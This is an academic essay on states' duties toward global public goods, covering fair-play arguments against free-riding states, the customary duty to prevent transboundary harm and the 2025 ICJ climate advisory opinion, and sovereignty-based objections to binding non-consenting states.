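Suppose the fish are worth 10 units to each country and the cap costs 6. If A pays for it alone, A ends up with 4 and B with 10. If they share the cost equally, each ends up with 7. A will build the cap either way, since 4 is better than nothing, and no court can make B pay. Armstrong considered it unjust for B to refuse to pay, even though refusing may be B's best choice.

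He then changed the example so that fishing by both countries had disturbed the geyser, and more fishing required a larger cap. Suppose each country has 30 boats and each boat adds 0.1 to the cost of the cap. The total is still 6, but B's boats now account for 3 of that. If B did not fish, A would pay only 3 and keep 7. In the original example, A would have had to pay 6 even if B did not exist.

Armstrong thought B's duty was clearer in the second version because B's use of the lake increases what A must pay. He called this kind of good a collective good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it but each user leaves less for the others. It is therefore not a global public good in the strict sense. The flood protection that forests provide comes closer, because protecting one more person does not make anyone else less safe.

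A forest's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide is a collective good. Armstrong imagined Arborea, a country that could develop most reliably by cutting down much of its rainforest. How much forest it must keep to avoid dangerous climate change depends on the whole world's emissions, not just its own. Other countries therefore add to Arborea's burden whenever they emit more.

This also determines who should pay. Armstrong would charge those who use the forest's capacity by emitting carbon dioxide, not everyone who benefits from a stable climate. Otherwise, the people most threatened by climate change might owe the most. He compared this with a tram system, where passengers should buy tickets even though other people also benefit from cleaner air and safer streets. But under a charge on current emissions, a rich country that has already cut its emissions could owe less than a poorer one that is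 still industrializing. His principle allows other principles, such as ability to pay, to correct for this.

### Innocent free riders and unwilling providers

Armstrong agreed with Simmons that it can be wrong to condemn someone who does not know that she is free riding. But he separated blame from what she owes. If a country does not realize that its emissions increase Arborea's costs, other states should explain this instead of accusing it of exploitation, but it still owes a share. If sincere denial removed the duty, Arborea would have to carry a larger burden each time another country persuaded itself that forests do not matter.

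Armstrong held that a country can't keep using up the world's capacity to absorb carbon while paying for none of it, even if it says it would prefer not to depend on the forests. It can avoid paying for the forests by offsetting its emissions elsewhere, because it has then already paid for the capacity it uses. A cheaper way of removing carbon could also make the forests less necessary.

This answers Lefkowitz's concession well in cases where each user adds to the others' costs. But its strength may come from harm as much as from fairness. When B's boats add 3 to the cost of the cap, A can complain that B is making A poorer, whether or not B has benefited from anything A has done. For pure public goods, where one more user adds nothing to the others' costs, Armstrong left open whether innocent ignorance weakens or removes the duty.

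Armstrong tried to show that people can free ride on a pure public good without adding to the burden of providing it. In his example, ten people will die unless they save 10 units of manna, a food, from a meteor storm. Those 10 units would be enough for any number of people. The ten discuss each sheltering enough plants for one unit, but then nine of them notice that the tenth is asleep. They go back to bed, knowing that he will have to save all 10 units when he wakes. He does so, furious and with no wish to help them. His burden is no greater than if he were alone in the world, but Armstrong thought the other nine were plainly free riding.

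The example is aimed at Simmons and others who thought that fair play applies only if providers intend to benefit other people. It works well against them, because the tenth man's anger hardly makes his treatment fairer. But the trick also makes the example more persuasive, since the nine had been discussing a fair arrangement and saw a chance to avoid it. A state that has never discussed sharing the work, and benefits when another state protects itself, is less obviously at fault.

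The same reply applies to Yasuní. Ecuador later allowed drilling there, but in a 2023 referendum most voters chose to stop it, although nobody had paid them to. If a provider's intentions don't matter, their willingness to bear the cost does not cancel what outsiders owe. A critic could answer that outsiders owe nothing for a gift, and Armstrong allowed that gifts may be an exception. But protecting a good does not make it a gift if the provider still expects others to pay their share.

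Simmons also found it "outrageous" that people might acquire obligations to a scheme they do not belong to. Armstrong replied that the absence of a joint scheme does not make it fair to leave one community with the whole burden, and may even be a reason to create such a scheme. In his version, therefore, a single country can create the duty by protecting something that others need, whereas the earlier conditions of fair play required several people to be cooperating already.

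### Paying for what a country gives up

Protecting a forest has direct costs, such as fighting fires and keeping out illegal loggers. It also has opportunity costs, which may be much larger, because the country gives up the income it would have earned by using the land in another way. Critics accused Ecuador of taking its own forest hostage. They could argue that if destroying the forest would be wrong, nobody should have to pay Ecuador to leave it alone.

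Armstrong replied that a duty to do something is different from a duty to bear the whole cost of doing it. He imagined a community that can put out wildfires only with water from a deep well. Drawing the water takes great strength, so the community assigns the work to its ten strongest members. One of them must spend $10 on travel, and another loses $10 that she would have collected elsewhere. Both have a duty to help, but the community should cover both losses, even though one member pays money out and the other fails to receive it.

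He recognized that the reason for the duty matters. Nobody would compensate a vandal for wages lost while doing community service. Arborea is more like the strong villagers, since it has a duty to protect the forest only because the forest is there.

This answers the charge of hostage-taking, but it does not show which lost income should count. We don't usually compensate a factory owner for sales lost by no longer poisoning a river, even if only that factory could have poisoned it. Not every oil exporter would have a good claim to payment for each barrel it left in the ground, either. Forgone income is also hard to measure, and a government that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate its plans. The case for paying is strongest when a poor country gives up an ordinary path to development because richer countries have used so much of the atmosphere's capacity for emissions.

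Armstrong argued only that those who benefit should share the costs, and set aside whether they must obey anyone's rules. He could therefore avoid the old dispute about political obligation and let states decide how to meet their share. This makes his conclusion easier for a sovereign state to accept, but less useful when an agreement needs every state to stop doing something, because a payment may not make up for continuing to do it.

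### Fair play as a ground of custom

Under customary law, a country that gains independence tomorrow must respect the immunity of foreign diplomats, although it had no part in creating that immunity. The legal theorist Emmanuel Voyiakis has argued that some customary rules are grounded in fair play, which would help explain how a practice among some states can create duties for another.

Diplomatic immunity seems a good candidate for a duty of fair play. A new country's envoys can work safely abroad because other governments accept a limit on their own powers. If the country relied on that protection while arresting foreign envoys at home, it would be taking advantage of those governments' restraint. The prohibition of genocide must have a basis other than fair play, because a state has no right to commit genocide even if it has never gained from anyone else's restraint.

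Fair play supports binding some states without their consent, but it does not fully fit existing law. A persistent objector that rejected diplomatic immunity but still claimed it for its own envoys might be legally exempt from the rule, even though exempting it would be unfair. Fair play also could not create a customary rule for a good that nobody has begun to provide.

### Three holdouts

The earlier example of ten states shows where these arguments differ. Nine of the states each give up 5 by restraining themselves, and the tenth gains 9 without giving up anything.

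Suppose a state's government welcomes the agreement and urges other states to keep to it, but refuses to contribute. If Lefkowitz's principle is applied to the treaty itself, the state owes a fair share, because it knowingly takes the benefit and thinks the benefit is worth the burden. Its public statements are evidence of both the knowledge and the judgment. The duty is moral rather than legal.

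Armstrong's argument also requires the state to contribute, but perhaps not to join. The nine members bear a total cost of 45, so an equal share among ten would be 4.5. If the tenth state pays the members 4.5 in total without restraining itself, every state ends up with 4.5, whereas if it restrains itself, every state ends up with 5. Payment removes the unfairness but leaves the ten states 5 poorer in total than restraint would. In the weakest-link version, payment could not replace restraint, because the good would not exist unless the tenth state also restrained itself.

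Treating fair play as the basis of customary law would help bind the tenth state only if a general practice of restraint had become law beyond the treaty. Fair play would then be an answer to the state's complaint that it had never agreed, because the state had welcomed the benefits all along. But nine states can follow their own treaty without thinking that outsiders have the same legal duty.

If the government sincerely believes that the others' restraint is worth only 1 to it, Lefkowitz would excuse it, even though its estimate is 8 too low. For Armstrong, whether the state owes a share depends on whether its use of the good adds to the others' burden. If it does, as with emissions that forests must absorb, the state owes a share whatever it believes. In the ten-state example, the tenth state's use adds nothing, because the other nine would each bear a burden of 5 even if it did not exist,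 so Armstrong leaves open whether it owes a share. Under customary law, the outcome depends more on when the state objected than on whether it was sincere.

A third government might value the good at its full 9 but be able to pay the 5 only by closing clinics. Because it accepts the benefit, it owes a fair share under Lefkowitz's principle, but the principle does not specify how large that share should be. Armstrong wrote more explicitly that a state's duty can shrink with its ability to pay, and may disappear if paying would push it into severe poverty. A state whose fair share is nothing is not a free rider. Other states can check a claim of inability to pay more easily than a claim of sincere disbelief, because they can look at the country's income and budget.

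Poverty excuses the state from paying. But the other nine would gain enough from its restraint to cover the whole cost, and if they made a reliable offer to do so, it could no longer cite poverty as a reason to refuse. If the poor state is the one protecting the good, as Ecuador proposed to do, the others owe it money.

States may not agree to such terms. In another 2023 article, Lefkowitz argued that a global climate treaty is politically feasible only if it leaves no state worse off. He defended this view against the objection that poor states would reject a treaty that required them to pay rich ones. Even if he is right about what states will accept, such a treaty could require a poor country to contribute more than its fair share.

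## Duties of states whose refusal endangers others

Fair play is a weak argument against a spoiler, because a state that destroys a good gets no benefit from it that it would have to repay. In the weakest-link version of the ten-state example, the nine states that held back from a dangerous activity could argue that their restraint helped give the tenth its lead. But even if the tenth state paid them a fair price for that lead, the danger would remain.

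The nine object to the danger. Suppose a villager cuts a hole in the fence against tigers so that his goats can reach better grass. He wrongs his neighbours even if he never agreed to the fence and lives on the rock that no tiger can climb. People have a duty not to expose others to serious harm without good reason, and this duty doesn't depend on consent or benefit. Lefkowitz relied on a duty of this kind when he denied that a sincere mistake could excuse violating people's basic rights.

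The duty doesn't cover every refusal that ruins a good. If the villager had declined to build his section, tigers could have come through the gap just as easily, but it would be less clear that he had harmed anyone. He would have failed to protect his neighbours, which is wrong only if he owed them protection. A country that doesn't vaccinate its people against a disease that others are trying to eradicate is in a similar position. The duty fits agreements to refrain from a dangerous activity much better, because a state that rejects such an agreement and continues the activity is itself creating the danger.

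Putting people at risk can also wrong them, even if no harm results. A driver who speeds past a school wrongs the children even if he hits none of them. But few people think that airlines wrong everyone who lives under a flight path, although airliners occasionally crash into houses. A workable duty must therefore prohibit only unreasonable risks, and it is difficult to decide which risks are unreasonable.

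### The customary duty to prevent harm

Customary international law contains a version of this duty, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), which concerns climate change, traces the duty to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia. Fumes from the smelter had damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941, an arbitral tribunal held that no state has the right to let fumes from its territory injure another state's land or people when the injury is serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing".

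In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had killed more than forty British sailors, the International Court of Justice ruled that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. In 1996, the Court added that states must respect the environment of areas that no state controls, such as the high seas.

The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must take every measure reasonably available to it but does not have to succeed. Suppose two states have chemical plants on a shared river. One state licenses its plant, inspects it and enforces the safety rules, but the plant leaks anyway. That state may have met its duty. The other state never inspects its plant, so it has not been diligent, even though the plant happens not to leak.

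The diligence required of a state depends on the danger and on the state itself. A state must look for the scientific information it needs, take account of international standards, assess the risks of major projects and sometimes consult its neighbours. It must take more care when harm is more probable or more serious, and a rich state must do more than a poor one. A state that lacks the means to obtain the science or act on it may not be at fault.

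This flexibility is fair to poor states, but it can leave a weakest-link good unprotected. A poor country may meet its duty by taking every precaution it can afford, yet one of its laboratories may still release a virus that endangers everyone. Other states would protect themselves better by paying for safer equipment than by insisting on the country's obligations.

### The 2025 climate opinion

In March 2023, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about climate change, and what legal consequences they face if they cause significant harm. The judges answered unanimously on July 23, 2025.

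Some governments had argued that the duty to prevent harm covers only direct damage across a border, like that from the smelter at Trail, and so does not apply to the climate. The Court disagreed, relying on what it had said in 1996 about areas beyond national control. It accepted that the danger comes from the sum of all emissions and that any one state's share may be difficult to identify, but said that states must still assess their emissions in combination with everyone else's. The Court called the required standard of diligence "stringent" because the risk is scientifically well established and affects every state.

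Under the Court's approach, a state must consider the combined effect, so it cannot excuse its conduct by calling the risk it creates insignificant on its own. Suppose ten states each do something that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster that year is almost 10%.

Some high-emitting countries had also argued that the climate treaties take precedence over other rules on what states owe. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion* (2025) singled out the Court's rejection of this argument as crucial. The rejection means that customary international law still applies alongside the treaties, so a party may owe more than the treaties require, and a state that leaves them keeps its customary duties.

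### States outside the climate treaties

The Court identified a second customary duty, to cooperate in protecting the environment, which requires states to make "good faith efforts" to find suitable forms of collective action. Treaties are the main way of doing this, but states "are not required to conclude" them, and the Court did not say that any state must join a climate treaty. States still can't treat cooperation as optional, or avoid scrutiny by calling their contributions purely voluntary.

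The United Nations text devotes little more than a paragraph to non-parties. A state that complies with the treaties fully and in good faith probably comes close to meeting its customary duties, though this is not guaranteed. A state outside the treaties may, "in certain instances", also meet those duties by cooperating with the parties in an equivalent way. If it does not cooperate this way, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies satisfy customary law.

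A holdout can therefore choose its own way of protecting the climate, but it has to show that its way is good enough. This avoids much of the difficulty that Lefkowitz's concession created for fair play. Other states can judge a government by what it has done about its emissions, which they can estimate fairly well from outside, without having to find out whether it sincerely considers the good worthless.

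Few states were outside the treaties when the Court gave its opinion. The UN climate convention had 198 parties and the Paris Agreement had 195. But in January 2026, the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time, and President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the convention. The United States has the world's second-largest annual emissions, so it could become the most important state to which the passage applies.

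Such a state might object that the Court was applying treaties to it indirectly, despite the rule in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention. The Court had been more cautious in 1969, when Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the North Sea seabed with West Germany according to a formula in a treaty that West Germany had not ratified. The Court held that the formula had not become custom, partly because many of the states using it were parties to the treaty and were simply applying it. Governments that submit climate plans under the Paris Agreement are also applying a treaty they have joined.

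But the formula would have been a new obligation for West Germany, whereas the duty to prevent harm already applied to every state. The Court used the climate treaties to help determine what that duty involves. This is a good answer on general matters, such as whether a state needs a serious plan to cut emissions, but it is less convincing for details the parties negotiated among themselves, such as the requirement to submit a new plan every five years.

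### What an advisory opinion can do

The Court gives an advisory opinion when a UN body asks it a legal question, and states have no obligation to obey the answer. The judges pointed out that the Court "states the existing law and does not legislate", and they did not decide whether any particular state had broken that law. The duties they described are binding because they come from custom and treaties, but a government does not commit a further violation by saying the Court misunderstood them.

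The opinion still makes a holdout's position harder to defend, because national judges, negotiators and campaigners can cite it. This is roughly the influence that Guzman hoped international tribunals would have. According to *A landmark climate verdict*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Court also found that states owe the duty to prevent climate harm to the international community as a whole. A state could therefore complain of a violation without proving that the holdout's emissions had harmed it, although it would need to show a causal link to claim compensation.

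The Court can hear a complaint only against a state that has accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States, China and Russia have not accepted it for disputes in general. So although the duty binds holdouts without their consent, the Court usually needs their consent to decide whether they have violated it.

### Mandatory multilateralism

In *Mandatory Multilateralism*, the legal scholars Criddle and Fox-Decent (2019) challenged the usual view that states may always choose whether to take part in multilateral arrangements. They argued that international law often requires participation, because states are equals and because they are joint stewards of some matters. They did not try to measure how often states comply.

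If two states have equal authority, neither should decide a shared matter alone. In 1984, for example, the Court held that a state cannot fix a maritime boundary with its neighbour without either an agreement or a decision by a third party. In the North Sea dispute, West Germany was not bound by the treaty's formula but still had to settle the boundary by agreement. A state that imposed a boundary would be treating its neighbour as a subordinate, even if the boundary were fair and the neighbour lost nothing. This argument can therefore support a duty to negotiate even where nobody can prove harm.

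Joint stewardship means that states collectively govern certain matters of transnational concern, such as the deep sea floor and endangered species. Criddle and Fox-Decent cited many examples, including the duty to cooperate in conserving fish on the high seas. They also cited the UN Charter, which requires the UN to ensure that non-members follow the Charter's principles as far as international peace and security require.

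The theory has been applied to disputes including the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which President Trump announced in 2017. The UN climate convention describes climate change as a common concern of humankind and calls for the "widest possible cooperation by all countries". If states have to govern climate change together, a state can't leave the main arrangement for doing so as freely as it might leave an ordinary club.

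The Paris Agreement allows parties to withdraw, so leaving it can hardly violate a duty to cooperate in every case. A state would more plausibly violate that duty if it left and then refused to work on any alternative, though even that can be hard to judge. When Trump announced the US withdrawal, he offered to negotiate new terms, and France, Germany and Italy replied that the agreement was not open to renegotiation. The offer may have been empty, since no serious talks followed. But a duty to negotiate applies to both sides, and a holdout with a reasonable counterproposal could say that the members were the ones refusing to cooperate.

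Another of their disputes shows how much states' duties depend on what they hold in common. Bolivia, which lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, asked the Court to declare that Chile had to negotiate giving it sovereign access to the Pacific. In 2018, the Court found that Chile had no such obligation. Bolivia had a strong interest in reaching the sea, but the coast belonged to Chile, just as the mountain wanted for a flood-warning station belonged to its owner. Similarly, the climate convention calls climate change and its effects a common concern, but it does not say that each country's coal and forests belong to everyone.

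A state that acts alone sometimes changes the law. In 1974, the International Court of Justice held that Iceland could not unilaterally exclude British boats from a fifty-mile fishing zone, and that the two countries had to negotiate. Iceland instead claimed 200 miles the following year and largely prevailed. Coastal states now generally have fishing rights out to 200 miles. A strict duty to negotiate might have delayed or prevented this change.

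### How likely and how grave

In the climate opinion, the Court said that the significance of a risk depends on its probability and severity together. One simple way to combine them is to multiply, which gives an expected loss of 10 for both a 10% chance of damage worth 100 and a 1% chance of damage worth 1,000. But many people would think the second risk calls for more caution, especially if the damage would be irreversible or too great for anyone to compensate.

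The severity of a feared harm is not enough by itself to create a duty. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, opponents went to court to stop it because they feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. But physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing equally energetic collisions for billions of years without that result. In the Court's view, a diligent state must not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks". This test excludes merely imagined dangers but leaves open how probable a catastrophe must be.

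It can also be wrong to impose a risk even when the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. Suppose an activity is worth 60 to one state but has a 1% chance of causing damage worth 5,000 to its neighbours. Their expected loss is 50, so the welfare argument favours the activity. The neighbours could still object that they would bear all the danger for another state's gain. The state might answer that objection by sharing its profits or insuring its neighbours against the damage, but not if the disaster would kill them or leave nobody able to pay.

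### When experts disagree

The Court said that states should determine "objectively" whether a significant risk exists. Sincere disbelief or a failure to consider the question properly would therefore be no excuse.

Requiring objectivity is easier than deciding who should provide it. For climate change, governments already had the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a scientific body with 195 member countries whose representatives review its summaries line by line. The states taking part in the case agreed that its reports were the best available science. Courts could not count on such agreement where experts are more divided, as they are about catastrophic risks from AI.

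The duty will restrain a holdout very little if the holdout itself judges the risk. If the states that fear harm judge it, the most anxious government can veto everyone else's activities. A majority vote may reflect governments' interests as well as the evidence. An independent panel seems better, but governments would have to agree on its members, and the panel might be divided.

Suppose two-thirds of such a panel put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and the other third put it at 20%. The average is almost 7%. A government that wanted to treat the chance as less than 1% would have to be about 95% sure that the minority was wrong. A two-to-one majority would not be enough to justify that confidence, though it might be justified if, for instance, the minority's predictions had repeatedly failed.

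A 1998 World Trade Organization ruling gives some support for listening to scientific minorities. The appeal judges accepted that governments may sometimes rely on the dissenting views of qualified and respected scientists, but they still ruled against the European Community's ban on hormone-treated beef because it did not rest on a proper assessment of the risk. The dispute concerned what a government may do to protect its own consumers, and requiring another country to abandon an activity at home is a larger step. The case for doing so is stronger when the precaution is temporary or places little burden on the state. It might be reasonable to require a state to postpone a dangerous experiment for a year of further tests even if the evidence could not justify a permanent ban.

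### Must a state obey one particular regime?

A duty to avoid harm usually leaves a state free to choose how. If a country outside the Paris Agreement replaces its coal plants with nuclear power, each tonne of carbon dioxide it cuts helps as much as a tonne cut by a party to the agreement. The Court recognized this when it accepted that equivalent cooperation from outside the treaties might be enough to meet the duty.

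States have less freedom to refuse a rule when safety depends on everyone following it. A driver in Britain must keep to the left even if he correctly believes that the country should have chosen the right, because driving on the right now would endanger everyone he meets. Similarly, a state might have to follow an inferior international rule, such as one for how ships pass each other, because other states already rely on it.

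Secrecy can also limit a holdout's freedom. If other states can't see whether it is handling a deadly virus safely, its own assurance gives them little reason for confidence. The holdout may then owe them inspections or equally good proof, even though it doesn't have to join the treaty that normally provides for inspections.

Many treaties contain terms that have little to do with preventing the danger, such as membership dues, patent sharing or extra votes for the founding states. A state that keeps the danger just as low by other means does not endanger anyone by rejecting these terms. A state may also object if the members ask it to bear an unfair share of the cost, and it may fairly ask them for help, but it is not entitled to continue the dangerous activity while they decide.

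## Replies from sovereignty and self-government

A state can accept that it has duties to others and still deny that other states may decide what those duties require. Its government might admit that it benefits from a treaty, or that its factories endanger its neighbours, but insist that its own people should choose how to respond. Defenders of the consent requirement have given four main reasons for leaving this choice to each state: a people should govern itself, weak states need protection from strong ones, states disagree about values, and an agreement may divide its burdens unfairly.

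### A people's right to govern itself

The argument from self-government starts with people's interest in having a say over the rules they live under. They have this say mainly through their own state, and a rule made by outsiders takes it away. Other states should therefore hold a state only to rules it has accepted on its people's behalf.

In *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law*, Lister (2011) based his defence of consent on John Locke's theory that governments get their authority from the consent of the governed. A familiar objection to Locke is that few citizens have actually consented to their government. Lister argued that cooperation between states is different enough to make actual consent possible and appropriate. For example, a state's officials can study a treaty before accepting or rejecting it, whereas citizens are born under a constitution without being asked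 to approve it. Lister thought states could enforce peremptory norms without consent, as long as lawyers define these norms narrowly, but most international law falls outside that class.

Buchanan (2004) denied that states' consent can make the international legal system legitimate. Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, agreed, partly because a state can consent to do something wrong. She thought international law gets its authority mainly from its ability to coordinate states that need to act together but reasonably disagree about how. She treated consent as an exception to that authority. On her view, if a democratic state refuses a treaty, the treaty can still be valid and bind the others, but the state that refused has no moral duty to obey it.

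Besson argued that disagreement calls for majority votes within a democracy but for consent between states, because citizens of a democracy are equals with a similar stake in its decisions, and the world's people do not yet form a community of that kind. In her view, people can for now hold those who make international rules to account mainly through democratic states, so giving each of those states an equal right to refuse is the best available way to give their people an equal voice.

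But other peoples also have a right to govern themselves, which limits what any one people may decide. In *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, Stilz (2024) compared a people's freedom with an individual's, which does not include the freedom to injure others. Rich countries' emissions may make some small island states uninhabitable, and their people would lose their homes and political institutions. Stilz concluded that those emissions are not an internal matter, and that a legitimate climate institution could limit them without violating anyone's rightful sovereignty. She would still leave each people to choose its own constitution and economic system, even if an international body could make those choices more efficiently.

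This answer works better against a state that causes harm than against one that only fails to help. If a people votes not to pay for an asteroid-deflection system that other countries will build anyway, it is deciding how to spend its own money, and nobody loses a home as a result.

The philosopher Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, would also limit the right to refuse in some of these cases. He argued that all states must cooperate on a few aims, including peace, the relief of severe poverty and the avoidance of global environmental disaster. Almost every state has endorsed these aims, but states can reasonably disagree about how to achieve them, and they learn more by trying different methods. A state may therefore refuse an agreement it thinks won't work, provided it acts in good faith and proposes a feasible alternative.

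Christiano did not extend this protection to a state that refuses because it wants to free ride, or because it holds beliefs that nearly all well-informed scientists reject. A state also may not insist on a separate scheme when having two would defeat the purpose. Rival sets of rules for fixing borders, for instance, could lead to war even if each would work well alone. A state that refuses on any of these grounds loses its protection. Others may then press it to join, or perhaps coerce it, if doing so is proportionate and prudent.

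Christiano's test is stricter than Lefkowitz's, which excused any sincere mistake. It also lets other states look beyond the holdout's motives and ask whether its alternative would work. But the community of states has to judge whether a refusal is reasonable, and in the ten-state example of an aggregate-effort good, none of the nine members is impartial, because each would gain 1 if the tenth joined.

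A democratic state that refuses for good reasons and endangers nobody can fairly deny that it has any legal duty under the agreement. If it refuses in order to free ride, the agreement still doesn't legally bind it, but it can't appeal to self-government to show that it is treating the other states fairly. Self-government is also no defence against the duty under customary international law to prevent harm, which protects other peoples' ability to govern themselves.

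### Governments that do not represent their people

Many holdouts are not democracies. Besson would not let them cite their refusal as a reason not to be bound, at least until they meet minimal democratic standards. Stilz held that a state may lose its claim against outside interference if it violates basic rights or does not represent its citizens' shared commitments. Citizens can share such a commitment even when they disagree about policy. Stilz voted against George W. Bush in 2004, but she accepted the procedure that re-elected him, so his government was not imposed on her as a foreign conqueror's would have been.

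In *The ethics of state consent to international law*, the political theorist Pavel (2025) was more cautious. She argued that international law can protect even an authoritarian state's sovereignty out of respect for its people, who may one day be able to govern themselves. But in her view, it should not protect a government's use of that sovereignty to commit large-scale abuses.

Caution seems right, because a dictator's lack of authority to speak for his people does not give other governments that authority. If those governments impose an expensive rule on his country, its people will pay for it, although nobody accountable to them chose it. On Lefkowitz's account, fair play doesn't justify making them pay either. The better grounds for restraining such a government are the danger it creates for others and its own people's interest in safety.

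Elected leaders can also use the consent requirement against their own people. As president of the Philippines, Rodrigo Duterte withdrew the country from the International Criminal Court while its prosecutor was examining thousands of killings in his campaign against drugs. The Philippine authorities nevertheless arrested him in March 2025 and surrendered him to the Court, which still had jurisdiction over crimes from the period when the country was a member.

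A government can represent its own people well and still treat outsiders badly. Álvarez, in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, criticized Christiano's account partly because democracies favour their own citizens. Christiano agreed that rich democracies had often failed poorer countries but did not think this was inevitable. Citizens already care about compatriots they will never meet, and some countries give much more foreign aid than others. Until more of that concern extends to foreigners, an elected government will often be a poor judge of what it owes people who can't vote for it.

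### Protection for weak states

Consent may matter most to small countries, which have few other means of resisting large ones. Besson argued that each state's equal right to refuse helps weak states avoid domination. If states could make rules without the consent of others, powerful states would probably write them, as Krisch found they did in much of the lawmaking he studied.

Powerful states may also decide which goods deserve a global agreement. This concern is common in Third World approaches to international law, a school of scholarship on how the law has served empires and their successors. In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), Antony Anghie argued that European jurists developed the idea of sovereignty partly to justify ruling peoples they considered uncivilized, and that similar thinking survives in later programmes of development and good governance.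 B. S. Chimni argued in "International Institutions Today" (2004) that a growing network of international institutions mainly serves powerful states and transnational business at poor countries' expense.

Economists can say whether a benefit is a public good, but governments must still decide which public goods to supply first. The Security Council quickly ordered every UN member to act against terrorist financing. It has never issued a comparable order on access to medicines, although malaria and tuberculosis kill far more people in poor countries than terrorism does.

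Anghie and Chimni give reasons to distrust rules made without poor countries' consent, but their work also gives reasons to doubt that formal sovereignty protects those countries. Pavel thought the protection was largely an illusion. During negotiations on the World Trade Organization's patent rules, the United States threatened to reduce access to its market for Brazil, India and others if they did not agree. It later threatened to cut aid to countries that would not promise not to surrender American soldiers and officials to the International Criminal Court.

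Suppose a poor country would lose 6 units by signing a treaty, and a rich country threatens to cut it off from a market worth 8 units if it refuses. The poor country signs, but its consent shows only that the treaty would harm it less than losing the market would.

The law of treaties offers little help in such a case. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. Some African, Asian and Latin American governments wanted the same rule for economic and political pressure, but the conference that wrote the Convention adopted only a separate declaration condemning such pressure.

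The legal historian Koskenniemi (2025) argued in *The Laws That Rule Us* that law is a less visible source of inequality in bargaining. Rules on property, contracts and debt help determine what each side has before anyone makes a threat. A government that owes money under foreign law and needs a licence to make a patented drug negotiates from a weak position, even if its vote counts as much as anyone's.

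Still, a right to refuse has value even when a state is penalized for using it. South Africa lost some US military aid because it declined to sign an agreement protecting Americans from the International Criminal Court. But the United States had to ask for South Africa's signature, which it would not have needed if powerful states could impose the rule without consent.

Pavel's main reply was that a weak state also suffers when other states are free to refuse. She drew on Immanuel Kant's argument that people's rights are insecure without shared public rules, because each person interprets his own rights, the strong impose their interpretations, and nobody can be sure that others will reciprocate. A small state with a right to its fishing grounds is in a similar position if its larger neighbour can refuse to let a court decide where they end. Some rules that bind every state could therefore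 protect the small state's independence better than an unlimited right to opt out.

She proposed that the International Law Commission draft a revised Vienna Convention. It would set out states' basic rights and duties, require them to submit disputes to impartial settlement, and let majorities or supermajorities decide certain matters, including climate change and the use of force. It would bind only the states that joined, until enough had joined for its rules to become customary law. That last step looks doubtful because the powerful states with the most to lose could object persistently or prevent a general practice from forming.

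Whether majority rule favors rich or poor states depends on how votes are weighted. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, has more than 130 members, just over two-thirds of the United Nations. If every state had one vote, these countries could pass rules by a two-thirds majority whenever they agreed, so the consent requirement might protect rich states more than poor ones. But rich states would probably insist on weighting votes by wealth, as the International Monetary Fund largely does, and poor states might then be worse off than under the consent requirement.

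A small country may have more to gain from common rules than a large one, so the need to protect weak states is a poor objection to legal duties as such. It counts much more strongly against letting powerful states write the rules or decide when to enforce them.

### Disagreement about values

The French jurist Prosper Weil defended consent as a neutral source of law in "Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?" (1983). He argued that states with opposed ideologies can share a legal system only if they can identify its rules without first agreeing on what is good. A communist government and a capitalist one can both check whether a state has ratified a treaty, but they are much less likely to agree on whether a rule expresses the conscience of humanity.

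Weil objected when lawyers ranked some norms above others because of the values they expressed, blurred the line between law and recommendation, or treated a custom as binding on states that had rejected it. He feared that whoever claimed to speak for the international community could then impose their values on everyone else.

When Weil wrote, newly independent countries had gained a majority in the UN General Assembly and were using its resolutions to call for a new economic order. His argument would have helped rich states resist those calls, whereas Besson wanted the requirement of consent to help weak states resist strong ones. It can do both, because it protects any state that would otherwise have to follow rules made by others.

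The rule that states are bound only by agreements they consent to is not fully neutral in its effects because, as Guzman complained, it favours existing arrangements. For example, if two neighbouring states disagree about whether clean air matters more than cheap steel, smoke from the steelworks keeps crossing the border.

Consent also can't be the source of every rule. As Besson explained, a treaty binds its parties because international law requires states to keep their agreements. If that requirement were only an agreement, states would need another rule to make it binding, and so on without end. Pavel similarly argued that states must already be equal for each one's consent to count equally.

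Weil could reply that states with very different values need a few basic rules of this kind to make any agreements at all. The dispute would then be about which rules are basic enough. A rule against making another country uninhabitable has a good claim to be one of them, since a people can't live by its own values if it has nowhere to live.

A state that disagrees with part of a consent-based treaty can often still join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state. The treaty must allow the reservation, which must not defeat the treaty's purpose. With an aggregate-effort good, a reservation may secure a useful contribution from a state that would otherwise contribute nothing. With a weakest-link good, it may be useless, because everyone's safety could depend on the provision the state rejects.

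Weil's argument is strongest against a supposed legal duty that rests only on other states' opinion of what the world should value. It is weaker when governments share a goal but disagree about the evidence. It does not excuse a state for breaking a rule it has accepted, including a rule that lets a majority decide.

### Unfair burdens

A holdout can also use the principle of fair play against the agreement. The principle requires only a fair share from each state, so a state can refuse an excessive demand without being a free rider. *Justice and Democracy in Climate Change Governance* adds a practical reason to listen to such complaints.

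According to that 2016 article, when no world government can impose limits on emissions, states are more likely to support and obey terms they consider fair.

In "Global Environment and International Inequality" (1999), the philosopher Henry Shue set out three principles for dividing such burdens. States that caused a problem and left others to bear the harm should do more to solve it. States with more resources should contribute more. Nobody should have to contribute if doing so would leave them without enough for a decent life. All three principles usually favour poor countries in climate negotiations, though they can conflict when a country with high past emissions has since become poor.

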